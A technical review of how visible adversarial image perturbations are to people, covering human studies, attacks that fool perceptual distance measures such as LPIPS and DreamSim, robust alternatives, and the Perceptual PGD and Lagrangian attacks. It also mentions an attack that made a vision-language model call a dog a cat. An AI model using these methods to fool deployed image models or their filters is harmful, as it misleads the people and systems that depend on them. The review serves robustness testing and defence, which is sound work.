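A same-or-different test shows whether people can tell an altered image from its seed. The viewer sees two images one after the other and says whether they were the same. Zhang, Isola and colleagues ran such a test alongside their work on LPIPS, showing each image for one second with a blank gap of a quarter of a second between them. Each participant judged 160 pairs plus 40 control pairs, of which 32 were identical and 8 contained heavy noise. The identical pairs are necessary because some people say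 "different" when they are unsure. If viewers call 10% of both the altered and the identical pairs different, there is no sign that they noticed the alteration.

The LPIPS weights are based on two-alternative forced choices, in which a viewer picks which of two altered images is closer to a reference. Viewers must choose even when both changes are obvious or both are invisible, so researchers can't tell from the answers which changes people can see. Because viewers can also decide for themselves which aspect of similarity to judge by, Zhang, Isola and colleagues added a same-or-different test, in which viewers say whether two images are identical, a question with one correct answer.

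In the third design, viewers see a single image without its seed and judge whether it looks real or modified. They may accept a recoloured wall as real because they cannot compare it with the seed, and may reject an untouched photograph because its lighting is strange.

### Changes that people only just notice

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers. Of these, 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that these norms match human perception, and half used them because other papers did.

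When an image distance agrees poorly with human observers, a limit on that distance produces two kinds of error. It accepts some images whose changes people notice (false acceptances) and rejects others whose changes people do not notice (false rejections). An attacker wastes attempts on false acceptances if a person inspects the images. False rejections give a defender a false sense of security, because the defender assumes that anyone would spot such a large change. They also remove images from a robustness test that could have exposed a model's errors.

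To measure the mismatch, Sen and colleagues had participants start from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and press an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time. Participants could return to the original at any point, and they submitted the image when they could only just see a difference. Each photograph was tested with ten kinds of change. Eight altered a chosen set of colour values by equal amounts, and two followed the direction of a real attack, one from the fast gradient sign method and one from PGD. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks.

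If a distance measure matches perception, images that people can only just tell apart from a seed should all be about the same distance from it. L∞ failed this test on the cat photograph, where the typical participant noticed a change to a central square of 101×101 pixels at 12 of the 255 steps, but a change to a rectangle of 8×12 pixels only at 35. An L∞ limit of 20 steps would therefore accept some visible changes to the square and reject some invisible changes to the rectangle. L2 also failed on the macaw, where people noticed the PGD perturbation at a distance of about 1,049 but a change to every colour value only at about 4,402 (with colour values from 0 to 255).

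Testing norms one by one leaves open whether some other norm would work. The general pixel norm is

Lp = (Σ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

and if s values each change by the same amount a, it equals a · s^(1/p). Two changes with the same s and the same a therefore have the same distance under every pixel norm. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at 62 steps and the changes around the eyes at 37. No choice of p can account for this difference, because pixel norms ignore where a change falls and people do not.

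In the panda image, people noticed a change to the large central square at 6.5 steps on average, but a change to the entire picture only at 9.9. This is another case where pixel norms don't match human perception, because changing more pixels by the same amount never makes a norm smaller. The researchers suspect that the edges of the square stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

Three other measures also failed. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one image's histogram of pixel values into the other's. People noticed a small rectangle at a much lower earth mover's distance than a change to the whole picture. The SSIM-based distance at which people noticed a change also varied with the kind of change. The third measure was the L2 distance between deep embeddings, the 2,048 numbers in the final hidden layer of the Inception V3 image classifier. On the macaw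 image, people only just noticed scattered red dots at a distance of 1.8 and a PGD perturbation at 13.6.

The researchers computed the PGD perturbation to change the output of Inception V3, so a small visible change moved that network's features a long way. This explains the result for embeddings and is a reason not to measure distance with the network under attack, but it doesn't show that features from other networks fail. The study did not test LPIPS.

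Sen and colleagues compared how much each measure varied across all the images that people could only just tell apart. The pixel norm with p = 3 varied least and the embedding most. They do not recommend the 3-norm as a model of perception because it still varied considerably. Three photographs are also too few to settle a ranking. Participants could switch directly between versions of an image, which can make a change flicker, so these thresholds may be lower than those in a test with a blank gap.

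Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, had already tested L0, L2 and L∞ by asking people to name what they saw in thumbnails of handwritten digits and small photographs. According to Sen and colleagues, people could put two altered thumbnails into different categories even though both were at the same pixel distance from the original. This experiment tested whether the correct answer stays the same, while the later study tested whether people notice a change, and a pixel limit can fail to ensure either. The two tests differ because people see a change in a normal-sized photograph well before they stop recognising its subject.

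### Seven attacks at three strengths

LPIPS matched human judgements much better in a study by Laidlaw and colleagues. They repeated the same-or-different test with its original timing, but each pair was a photograph and an adversarial copy of it. They made the copies with seven attacks, each at a small, medium and large limit. One attack limited L∞ distance and another limited L2 distance. Three others altered the image's JPEG representation, bent the picture slightly or shifted its colours, and the last two searched under an LPIPS limit in different ways. Each attack targeted a classifier trained to resist it.

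People on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave about 14,000 annotations of 2,800 image pairs. They said "different" for 4.1% of the identical control pairs, so a similar rate for an attack would mean that people hardly noticed it.

For each attack, the researchers compared the share of "different" answers with the average LPIPS distance, using the simpler version of LPIPS that has no weights fitted to human choices. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet and almost as high with ResNet-50. Even distances from a network with random parameters matched the human answers better than L2 distances did.

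Part of this correlation arises because each attack ran at three strengths, and any sensible distance rises with visibility as an attack gets stronger. More usefully, LPIPS gave similar distances to different attacks that people found about equally visible, such as bending and recolouring, while pixel norms gave them very different distances. LPIPS is therefore a better basis than a pixel norm for comparing different kinds of attack at equal visibility.

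Pixel limits are still common, and Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested whether people notice perturbations at the usual settings. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, they surveyed 330 people about photographs of birds resized to 224×224 pixels. Participants saw one image at a time and said whether it had been perturbed. Each survey used ten photographs, each in an untouched version and at L∞ limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, for 50 images in total. People mostly missed the two smallest perturbations, but a majority detected the changes at 4/255, and more than 80% did at 8/255.

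The instructions included an example at 8/255, and participants saw the same bird at every strength, so they knew what to look for and could compare versions from memory. Someone who saw one of these images unprepared would probably notice less. Even so, the results suggest that 8/255 should not be called imperceptible without further evidence. Attacks that must transfer from a surrogate usually need a limit at least that high. The dog photograph that Qwen3-VL described as a cat had a limit of 4/255, the lowest at which most people in this survey noticed a change, though perturbations made for a VLM may look different from those made for a bird classifier.

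### Ratings of images shown alone

In *SCOOTER*, the largest of these studies of altered images seen alone, Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks that have no pixel limit. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and NCF recolour regions. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 4/255.

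The 346 participants had passed a colour-vision test and picked out the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). All the altered images had fooled the classifier. No image was marked as the original of another, and because the images were selected at random, participants might not see both versions of the same photograph.

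Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to assess whether an attack was imperceptible. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for this because it may fail to detect a real difference in a small study. In an equivalence test, the two average ratings are assumed to differ by more than a stated margin unless there is enough evidence that they do not. The researchers set the margin at 0.2 points in either direction, based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups of participants.

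None of the six attacks passed. The gaps between real and altered images ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 points, at least five times the margin, so these failures are not due to a shortage of data.

| Attack | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap | Ratings per altered image | Best correlation, any of 15 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 10.4 | 0.10 |
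| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 8.8 | 0.46 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 2.3 | 0.14 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 2.2 | 0.27 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 3.4 | 0.17 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 1.7 | 0.15 |

AdvPP and NCF are at opposite ends of the table. NCF fooled the classifier on 92.2% of photographs, but people rated its heavily recoloured images −1.69 on average, close to "definitely modified". AdvPP mostly sharpened edges and distorted parts of the background. People rated its images −0.52 on average, but it succeeded on only 8.1% of photographs. A tester who looked only at the success rate would prefer NCF and might still describe its changes as imperceptible. Among the other attacks, those that succeeded less often didn't always look less modified. For example, cAdv succeeded less often than ACA and also looked more modified.

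The real photographs also received lower ratings in the AdvPP and ACA studies than in the others. Participants in those two studies spent about 23 minutes on the task, compared with 18 or 19 in the others, and seem to have become suspicious of all the images. A mean rating for altered images is therefore hard to interpret without the same participants' rating for real ones.

The choice of target probably made the changes more visible, because a classifier that resists small pixel changes forces an attack to make larger ones. Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which computes its changes on several surrogate models and stops as early as it can. Only 108 of its images (3.6%) fooled the same classifier. People rated these images −0.52 on average, compared with 0.49 for real photographs, so this attack also failed the equivalence test.

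A human study of one attack costs about £215 ($293), mostly for payments to participants, so the researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, rate every image on the same scale. This would cost about $4.90 for a full set of 2,966 images. GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs and negative ratings to between 88.7% and 94.7% of the images from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack. But it gave negative ratings to only 61.4% of the ACA images and 29.5% of the AdvPP images, although people could tell both groups from real photographs. A tester can use such a model as a first screen and skip the human study if it flags most of an attack's images, since people will probably notice them too. Human viewers are still needed if it flags few.

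### A correlation of 0.94 and correlations below 0.3

Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, including PSNR, SSIM, MS-SSIM and LPIPS. For each attack, they correlated the measure's score for every altered image with the average human rating of that image. TOPIQ, a neural network that scores image quality, matched human ratings most consistently. Its correlation was 0.46 for SemAdv but slightly negative for cAdv. No measure had a correlation above 0.3 for any of the five attacks other than SemAdv.

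These numbers seem to conflict with the correlation of 0.94 for LPIPS. One reason is that 0.94 describes averages over groups of images, while the *SCOOTER* figures describe single images within one attack. To see how much this can matter, suppose an attack runs at three strengths on two photographs, one of gravel and one of clear sky, and a measure gives both photographs the same distance at each strength.

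| Strength | Distance | People who notice, gravel | People who notice, sky | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Medium | 0.4 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Strong | 0.6 | 60% | 100% | 80% |

Distance and visibility have a correlation of 1 across the three averages, but only 0.65 across the six individual images. Among images at the same strength, the distance does not predict which one people will notice. It can also rank images in the wrong order, since more people notice the sky at 0.4 than the gravel at 0.6.

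Averaging also reduces noise in the human answers. Laidlaw and colleagues had several hundred judgements for each attack at each strength, enough to estimate the share of people who noticed the change to within a few percentage points. In *SCOOTER*, many images had only two or three ratings. NCF images had 1.7 on average, and most of those ratings were near the bottom of the scale. With so few ratings and so little variation to predict, even a perfect measure would have shown only a modest correlation for NCF images.

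For AdvPP, the best measure reached a correlation of only 0.10 with human ratings. Noise does not explain this, because the images had about ten ratings each and their average rating was well inside the scale. A more likely reason is that participants judged whether an image looked real without knowing its seed, while all 15 measures give the difference between an image and its seed. The mismatch is obvious for ACA, which produces new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. ACA had the lowest average TOPIQ score of the six attacks, but people rated its images as more real than those of DiffAttack, cAdv and NCF.

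Averaging by attack did not remove this disagreement. The rank correlation between the six attacks' average TOPIQ scores and average human ratings is 0.37. Six attacks are too few for a precise estimate, but 0.37 is far below 0.94. The high LPIPS correlation therefore came partly from averaging and partly from a test in which people compared each copy with its seed. The earlier study's attacks also differed in that they had limits on how far they could move from the seed and covered a planned range of strengths.

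Measures that compare whole collections of images did even worse. The Fréchet distance compares summaries of the features of the real and altered images, and a low value is supposed to mean that the two collections look alike. It was lowest for NCF, whose images people found the most obviously modified, and highest for AdvPP, whose images they found the least obviously modified. Sample size may explain much of this reversal. The Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small collections, and AdvPP produced only about 240 successful images, compared with more than 2,700 for NCF.

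### Using a limit on one image

A tester can use an LPIPS limit to control how visible the changes in a batch of images are on average, if the images and kinds of change resemble those in a study with viewers. The limit does not show that any particular image looks unchanged. In the invented example, even a limit of 0.2 admits a sky photograph whose change 40% of people notice. Tightening the limit reduces false acceptances like this one but also excludes more images whose changes nobody would see.

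To make a claim about one image, a tester needs many people to look at it, and existing collections of judgements have too few viewers per image. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) points out that each same-or-different pair in the LPIPS data has answers from three people, so the share who said "different" can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Even if all three said "same", up to 63% of people could still notice the change, at the usual 95% confidence level. With five viewers, the figure is 45%. To show that fewer than 10% of people notice, a tester needs 29 viewers who all say "same".

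Even that standard is hard to meet, because people make mistakes. At the 4.1% false-alarm rate in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, at least one of 29 viewers would call two identical images different about 70% of the time. A tester would need even more viewers and would have to compare their answers with those for identical pairs.

Making the claim about the whole batch is usually more practical. The tester draws a random sample of the images that passed the limit, shows people each one next to its seed, and reports the share of "different" answers together with the share for identical pairs. The report should also state how long people looked and whether they could switch between the images or zoom in, because someone who sees each image for only a second may miss a change that is obvious when flipping between them.

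## Attacks on the distance measure itself

LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim all compare features from neural networks trained on images. A small pixel change can shift these features a lot, which also changes any distance computed from them. To attack the measure, a tester can run the usual PGD loop with the distance as the loss. Reversing the sign of each step lowers the distance instead of raising it. To increase an image's distance from its own seed, the search has to start from a slightly altered copy of the seed, because the distance is at its minimum at the seed and the gradient there is zero.

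An attack on the distance measure can raise the measured distance of a barely visible change, causing a false rejection, or lower that of an obvious change, causing a false acceptance. A falsely accepted image may have a different correct answer from the original, so the test can count a correct response as a failure. A search for adversarial examples under an LPIPS limit can produce false acceptances unintentionally, because it keeps any image that makes the model fail and scores below the limit.

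### Flipping a choice between two images

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, started from the judgements behind LPIPS, in which people chose which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. They kept the 12,227 cases where all the judges agreed, and perturbed the patch people had chosen until the measure ranked the other one as closer. If the two patches start at distances of 0.2 and 0.4, the attack succeeds when it pushes the first distance above 0.4 while the patch still looks the same, so that people would still choose it. This is an error towards false rejection, because a barely visible change has raised the distance.

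The table covers cases where the measure agreed with people before the attack. PGD could change each colour value by just under 4 of the 255 steps, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by about 6. A third attack changed a single pixel and needed only the measure's output. WaDIQaM-FR is a neural network that predicts image quality.

| Measure | Flipped by FGSM | Flipped by PGD | Flipped by one pixel |
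|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 27% | 21% | 67% |

A perturbation can't change the L2 distance to the original by more than its own L2 size, so the L2 ranking of the two patches flips only when they were almost equally far from the original to begin with. The share of rankings that flip therefore depends on how often a measure gives the two patches nearly equal distances, as well as on how easily an attack can change those distances. When LPIPS with AlexNet ranked the patches differently from people before the attack, its two distances were typically much closer together (0.024 apart, compared with 0.169 when it agreed with people), and PGD flipped 99% of those cases.

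The low PGD figure for DISTS does not hold for all images. On pictures from an image-compression contest, PGD flipped 87% of DISTS's choices at 256×256 pixels and 33% at 768×768. It flipped at least 99.7% of the choices made by LPIPS with AlexNet at both sizes.

Ghildyal and Liu inspected the images themselves and judged the perturbations invisible. They did not ask new participants to repeat the choices, so the claim that people's choices stay the same is based only on their inspection and the small size of the changes.

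They also tested whether an attack on one measure works on others, using a spatial attack, which bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours. The attack flipped the choice of LPIPS with AlexNet in 4,658 of 11,303 cases, and they kept the 2,726 images whose distortion they could not see. These images flipped 6% of the correct choices for DISTS, 6% for LPIPS with VGG, 4% for SSIM and 31% for PIM, a measure designed to tolerate small shifts. Adding 20 steps of PGD, also computed on LPIPS with AlexNet, raised the shares to 33% for DISTS, 43% for LPIPS with VGG, 26% for SSIM and 39% for PIM.

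Checking an image with a second measure therefore helps, but both measures can fail on the same image. In a similar test that used only PGD, on 256×256 images for which people had strong preferences, no other measure flipped in more than about 11% of cases.

### Invisible changes with a large distance

A limit on distance compares an altered image with its own seed, so a more direct attack increases the measured distance between those two. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, attacked LPIPS this way with an L∞ limit of 0.05. Nearly all the altered photographs had an LPIPS distance above 0.5, a level the researchers associate with visible differences, yet they describe the changes as nearly imperceptible. If colour values run from 0 to 1, however, the limit is almost 13 steps in 255, and more than 80% of people in Redgrave and Czajka's survey noticed changes of 8 steps. Some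 of the large LPIPS distances may therefore reflect changes that people can see.

The evidence that DreamSim can be fooled is stronger because the perturbation was much smaller. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) attacked it on 500 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs with an L2 limit of 1.0. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, a change of that size moves each colour value by about two-thirds of one step in 255 and gives a PSNR of about 52 dB. The average DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy rose from 0 to 0.6. *LipSim* also reports photographs of visibly different scenes at about the same DreamSim distance as attacked copies that looked identical to the originals. A filter based on DreamSim would falsely reject such copies.

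They also perturbed the reference picture to change which of two other pictures DreamSim rated as closer to it. DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96.2% to 46.3% at an L2 limit of 0.5 and to 0.9% at 2.0. Altering the reference changes both distances at once, so this experiment does not show which distance's error caused a wrong choice.

### Visible differences with a small distance

Ghildyal and Liu reversed their attack to test for errors in the direction of false acceptance. They perturbed the patch that looked less like the original, and LPIPS with AlexNet then ranked it as closer in 60% of the cases it had previously got right. This doesn't show that the perturbed patch would pass a strict distance limit, because it only had to be ranked closer than another distorted patch.

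A search without a pixel limit can expose much larger errors in the distance measure. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started from a grey image and changed it to maximize its CLIP similarity to a photograph, but the result looked like noise. Ding and colleagues had earlier found a milder form of this error when they started from a noisy image and reduced its LPIPS distance, which left visible artefacts.

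False acceptances can also begin with ordinary photographs. Croce and colleagues classified photographs by finding each one's nearest match in a labelled collection. With perturbations of up to 8/255, they changed the nearest match under plain CLIP to a picture from a chosen wrong category for about 89% of photographs. By CLIP's measure, each of these photographs was now closer to a picture with different content than to any picture of its own kind.

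### Training the measure on attacked images

R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS. At each step, a search perturbs one of the two distorted patches to make the measure's prediction of which patch people chose as wrong as possible. Training then adjusts the channel weights to improve the prediction on the perturbed patch. The AlexNet features stay fixed, so training can only give less weight to channels that are easy to perturb.

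R-LPIPS agrees with people slightly less than LPIPS does. Averaged over the six kinds of distortion, it scores 69.2% and LPIPS 69.8%, mostly because R-LPIPS scores 3.6 points lower on traditional distortions such as noise and blur. R-LPIPS is modestly more robust to attack. When PGD perturbs one patch by up to 8/255, it scores 62.4% and LPIPS 59.9%.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also report that R-LPIPS distances stay far below 0.5 under the attack that pushed LPIPS above 0.5. This comparison is hard to interpret because R-LPIPS may give smaller distances for all images. Dividing every LPIPS value by ten, for example, would make attacked copies seem close to their seeds, but it would do the same for images with obvious changes. One of their results is consistent with such a difference in scale. They attacked a classifier trained to resist LPIPS-limited changes, and its accuracy was 9.8% with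 a limit of 0.5 on LPIPS and 0.2% with the same limit on R-LPIPS, as one would expect if 0.5 on R-LPIPS allows larger changes. A tester who switches to R-LPIPS therefore needs to calibrate the limit again with viewers, or the switch may reduce false rejections but increase false acceptances.

### A bound on how fast the distance can change

LipSim gives a guarantee instead of relying on training against known attacks. Its network f is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes by more than its input does:

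‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The designers achieved this by building the network from layers that cannot stretch the difference between two inputs. The embeddings have length 1, so the distance from x to another image z is d(x, z) = 1 − f(x) · f(z). If x changes by δ, then

|d(x + δ, z) − d(x, z)| = |(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(z)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

Suppose an altered image is at a distance of 0.30 from its seed. Any further change with an L2 size of 0.10 leaves the distance between 0.20 and 0.40. If the limit is 0.45, no change that small can get the image rejected, and if the limit is 0.15, none can get it accepted.

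The bound is tighter when the attack starts from the seed image itself. For vectors of length 1, the distance equals half the squared length of their difference, so it cannot exceed ½‖δ‖₂². With an L2 limit of 1.0, LipSim's distance can be at most 0.5, while the attack on DreamSim with the same limit reached 0.6 on average.

These guarantees cover only very small changes. The copy brightened by 8/255 in the earlier example has an L2 distance of 12.2 from the original, and for a change of that size the bound allows every possible value of the perceptual distance. The bound also doesn't ensure that different pictures get a large perceptual distance, since a network that gave every image the same embedding would satisfy it and accept everything. Agreement with human judgments has to come from training. LipSim was trained first to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings and then on NIGHTS, the DreamSim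 picture sets.

LipSim can also certify the choice of which of two pictures is closer to a reference. The certified radius is the difference between their distances to the reference, divided by the distance between their embeddings. If the distances are 0.20 and 0.29 and the embeddings are 0.5 apart, the radius is 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18, so no change to the reference with an L2 norm below 0.18 can reverse the choice.

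LipSim agrees with people on 85.6% of the NIGHTS sets, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. On 62.9% of the sets, LipSim's agreement is guaranteed to hold under any change with an L2 size up to 36/255 (0.14). For changes up to 108/255, that share falls to 11.2%. Training LipSim for a wider gap between the two distances it compares raises these guaranteed shares to 66.4% and 23.5%, but lowers agreement on unaltered images to 82.9%.

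*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) keeps the network of an existing measure such as LPIPS, DISTS or DreamSim. It adds random noise to the network's features, retrains only the small final part, and takes the median of 2,000 noisy scores. To convert the noise level into a limit on pixel changes, it divides the level by the largest factor by which the network stretches a tiny change to that image. For example, a noise level of 0.1 and a factor of 5 give an L2 limit of 0.02. This limit is approximate because the factor can differ for larger changes, whereas LipSim's bound holds for changes of any size.

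### Measures built on robust CLIP

Croce and colleagues trained an image encoder, then used it to measure distance. Their main method, FARE, perturbs an ImageNet photograph by up to 4/255 and trains the encoder to give the perturbed copy nearly the same embedding as the original CLIP gives the clean photograph. They trained the basic version, R-CLIP, without human judgements of similarity, and trained a second version further on NIGHTS, a dataset of such judgements.

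The comparison used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, to perturb the reference picture by up to 4/255. The patches in the table are from the data used to develop LPIPS.

| Measure | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | Patches | Patches, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
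| LipSim (wide gap) | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| R-CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| R-CLIP, trained on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Robust training made CLIP agree with people more often on these two tests, but it lowered the encoders' accuracy in classifying unperturbed images. Croce and colleagues suggest that training against small perturbations suppresses features that mean nothing to people and leaves those tied to shape and content. Even the best version still scores low on patches under attack, and patches are closer to what a tester needs to judge whether a small distortion is visible.

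R-CLIP also makes fewer false acceptances. Repeating the search from a grey image recovered recognisable versions of the photograph, although some were mirrored.

R-CLIP has no certificate, so its scores depend on the strength of the attack. For example, Ghazanfari and colleagues report that LipSim's agreement at an L∞ limit of 0.03 is 75.3% under ordinary PGD but 15.2% under APGD. Croce and colleagues checked their own scores with more search steps and with a black-box attack, and neither reduced them much.

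### Use in tests of vision-language models

The R-LPIPS, LipSim and R-CLIP papers apply their measures to classifiers, image retrieval and content filtering. None of them tests whether its measure is useful for limiting or filtering test images for a VLM. Ordinary LPIPS is still used for image attacks, and *DASH* (2025) and *GreedyPixel* (2025) both report it for attacks on image classifiers.

A robust measure matters most when the search for test images uses the distance as its limit, because the search can then exploit the measure's errors. If a tester computes LPIPS only after the search, the search was not optimized to keep that score low, but the transfer results show that a perturbation made for one network can still change a distance based on another.

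Before choosing an encoder for a distance limit, a tester can also check how it responds to ordinary image changes, using a score proposed in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026). The tester applies one kind of change at several strengths, finds the two versions of the image whose embeddings are furthest apart, and halves the distance between them. If the score is high for a change that people barely notice, a limit based on that encoder may reject valid tests even when nobody is attacking it.

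## Generating images within a distance limit

Clipping keeps an image within a pixel limit, but it cannot enforce a limit on LPIPS, which depends on all the colour values together. The set of images within an LPIPS limit is also not convex, so the average of two permitted images can lie outside it. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) points out that no formula gives the nearest permitted image when a search has left the set.

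Laidlaw and colleagues developed two searches that work under an LPIPS limit, Perceptual PGD and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA). Both scale the normalised features of each layer by the layer's size, join them into one long vector φ(x), and measure

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

This distance is the square root of the LPIPS formula given earlier, with every weight equal to 1. The usual limit of 0.5 on this distance therefore corresponds to 0.25 in that formula. A tester who applies the 0.5 limit without taking the square root allows larger changes.

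### Perceptual PGD

Like ordinary PGD, Perceptual PGD alternates between a step that raises the loss and a step that returns the image to the permitted set. The first step is harder to choose than in ordinary PGD, because two steps that change the pixels equally can move the image very different LPIPS distances.

To predict the LPIPS size of a step, the method uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that lists how fast each feature changes as each colour value changes. A small step δ changes the features by about Jδ and raises the loss by about ∇L · δ. The best step of measured size η therefore solves

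maximise ∇L · δ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η,

and the solution is

δ\* = η (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L / ‖(J⁺)ᵀ∇L‖₂.

J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J, which is used in place of the inverse when a matrix is not square. The numerator sets the direction of the step, and the denominator scales it to the measured size η.

For example, if an image has only two colour values and the distance measure responds four times as strongly to the second as to the first, then J = diag(1, 4). If raising either value increases the loss at the same rate, ∇L = (1, 1). Then JᵀJ = diag(1, 16), and its inverse turns (1, 1) into (1, 0.0625). The vector in the denominator is (1, 0.25), which has length 1.03, so δ\* ≈ η(0.97, 0.06). The first value changes 16 times as much as the second. Ordinary PGD would change both equally, and could change each by only 0.24η to keep the same measured size, so the loss would rise by 0.49η instead of 1.03η.

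The step goes where the distance measure is least sensitive. This is useful if the measure responds weakly to the first value because people can hardly see it change, but the calculation is the same if people can easily see the change and the measure barely registers it. If the response to the first value were ten times weaker, the step would change that value about ten times as much at the same measured distance. If there were no response, the formula would break down because the value could change without limit.

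In *E-LPIPS* (2019), an attack moved an image towards an unrelated target while holding its LPIPS distance from the source fixed, and produced images that looked nothing like the source. The paper's own measure averages LPIPS over random transformations of the images. When the same attack was run on that measure, the images stayed much closer to the source.

For an image of 224×224 pixels, JᵀJ would have 150,528² entries, or about 22.7 billion, so inverting it is impractical. Laidlaw and colleagues instead solve JᵀJδ = ∇L approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the product of JᵀJ with one vector v at a time. They estimate Jv by moving the image slightly along v and recording how the features change:

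Jv ≈ (φ(x + hv) − φ(x)) / h, with h = 0.001.

Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in a network, then multiplies the result by Jᵀ. The method runs five rounds of this. Two rounds would solve the two-value example exactly, but five give only an approximate direction for a full image.

If the step takes the image beyond the limit, the search has to bring it back. Laidlaw and colleagues tried bisection and Newton's method for this. Bisection blends the image with its seed. It tries half of the perturbation, then three quarters if that was within the limit or a quarter if it wasn't, and continues for ten rounds. Newton's method follows the gradient of the distance, so it mainly removes the changes that add most to it. If the image is 0.10 over the limit and the distance falls by 2 for each unit of movement, the method moves the image by (0.10 + 0.01)/2 = 0.055, where 0.01 is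 a small safety margin. It usually takes two or three such moves.

The choice of projection method can greatly affect the test result. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked a classifier trained to resist LPIPS-limited changes, using photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and measuring distance with AlexNet. Perceptual PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to 45.2% with bisection and to 28.7% with Newton's method. Testing with bisection alone would have made the classifier seem considerably more robust than it was.

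### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

LPA lets the search leave the permitted set but charges for it. It maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the limit and equals λ times the excess distance outside it. Suppose going 0.1 beyond the limit would raise the loss by 0.5. With λ = 1 the penalty is only 0.1, so the search can still increase the loss minus the penalty by exceeding the limit. With λ = 10 the penalty is 1, which is more than the increase in loss, so exceeding the limit by that amount lowers the total.

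The right λ differs between images, so LPA searches for it. LPA starts with λ at 0.01 and runs a full gradient search. If the result is outside the limit, it multiplies λ by 10 and runs the gradient search again, for five runs in total. If the image is still outside the limit at the end, LPA applies the same kind of projection as Perceptual PGD.

Inside the limit, LPA follows the plain gradient of the loss instead of solving for the best perceptual step. It scales each step to a chosen LPIPS size, which starts at ε and shrinks to a tenth of that. By the paper's formulas, 40 steps under an AlexNet limit take 612 forward passes with LPA and 800 with Perceptual PGD if both use bisection, compared with 40 for ordinary PGD.

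LPA was also the stronger attack, reducing the same classifier's accuracy to 2.4%, compared with 28.7% for Perceptual PGD. However, its changes were easier to see. In Laidlaw and colleagues' viewer study, people noticed 27% of LPA's changes at a limit of 0.5, compared with 9% of Perceptual PGD's. LPA may use more of the permitted distance or find changes that LPIPS underestimates.

The same approach works with other measures. Ghazanfari and colleagues used R-LPIPS in both attacks. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses a similar method with SSIM and sets separate minimum values for the brightness fraction and the pattern fraction. Its method adjusts the multipliers continuously during the search instead of between runs. Because the problem is not convex, the method may miss the best permitted image.

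Projection takes a lot of computation, and *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* avoids it by perturbing a network's features directly. Each layer then has an ordinary L2 limit, and bringing a perturbation back within that limit takes little computation. This suits training, but the method cannot supply test images because there may be no image that produces the perturbed features.

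### Measuring distance with the tested network or another one

Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack self-bounded if LPIPS uses features from the tested network, and externally bounded if it uses features from a different network. An attack has to change something inside the tested network to cause an error. In a self-bounded attack, changes to that network's features count towards the distance, so the search must alter the output while keeping the earlier features nearly the same. In an externally bounded attack, the tested network's features can change freely as long as the other network's features stay nearly the same.

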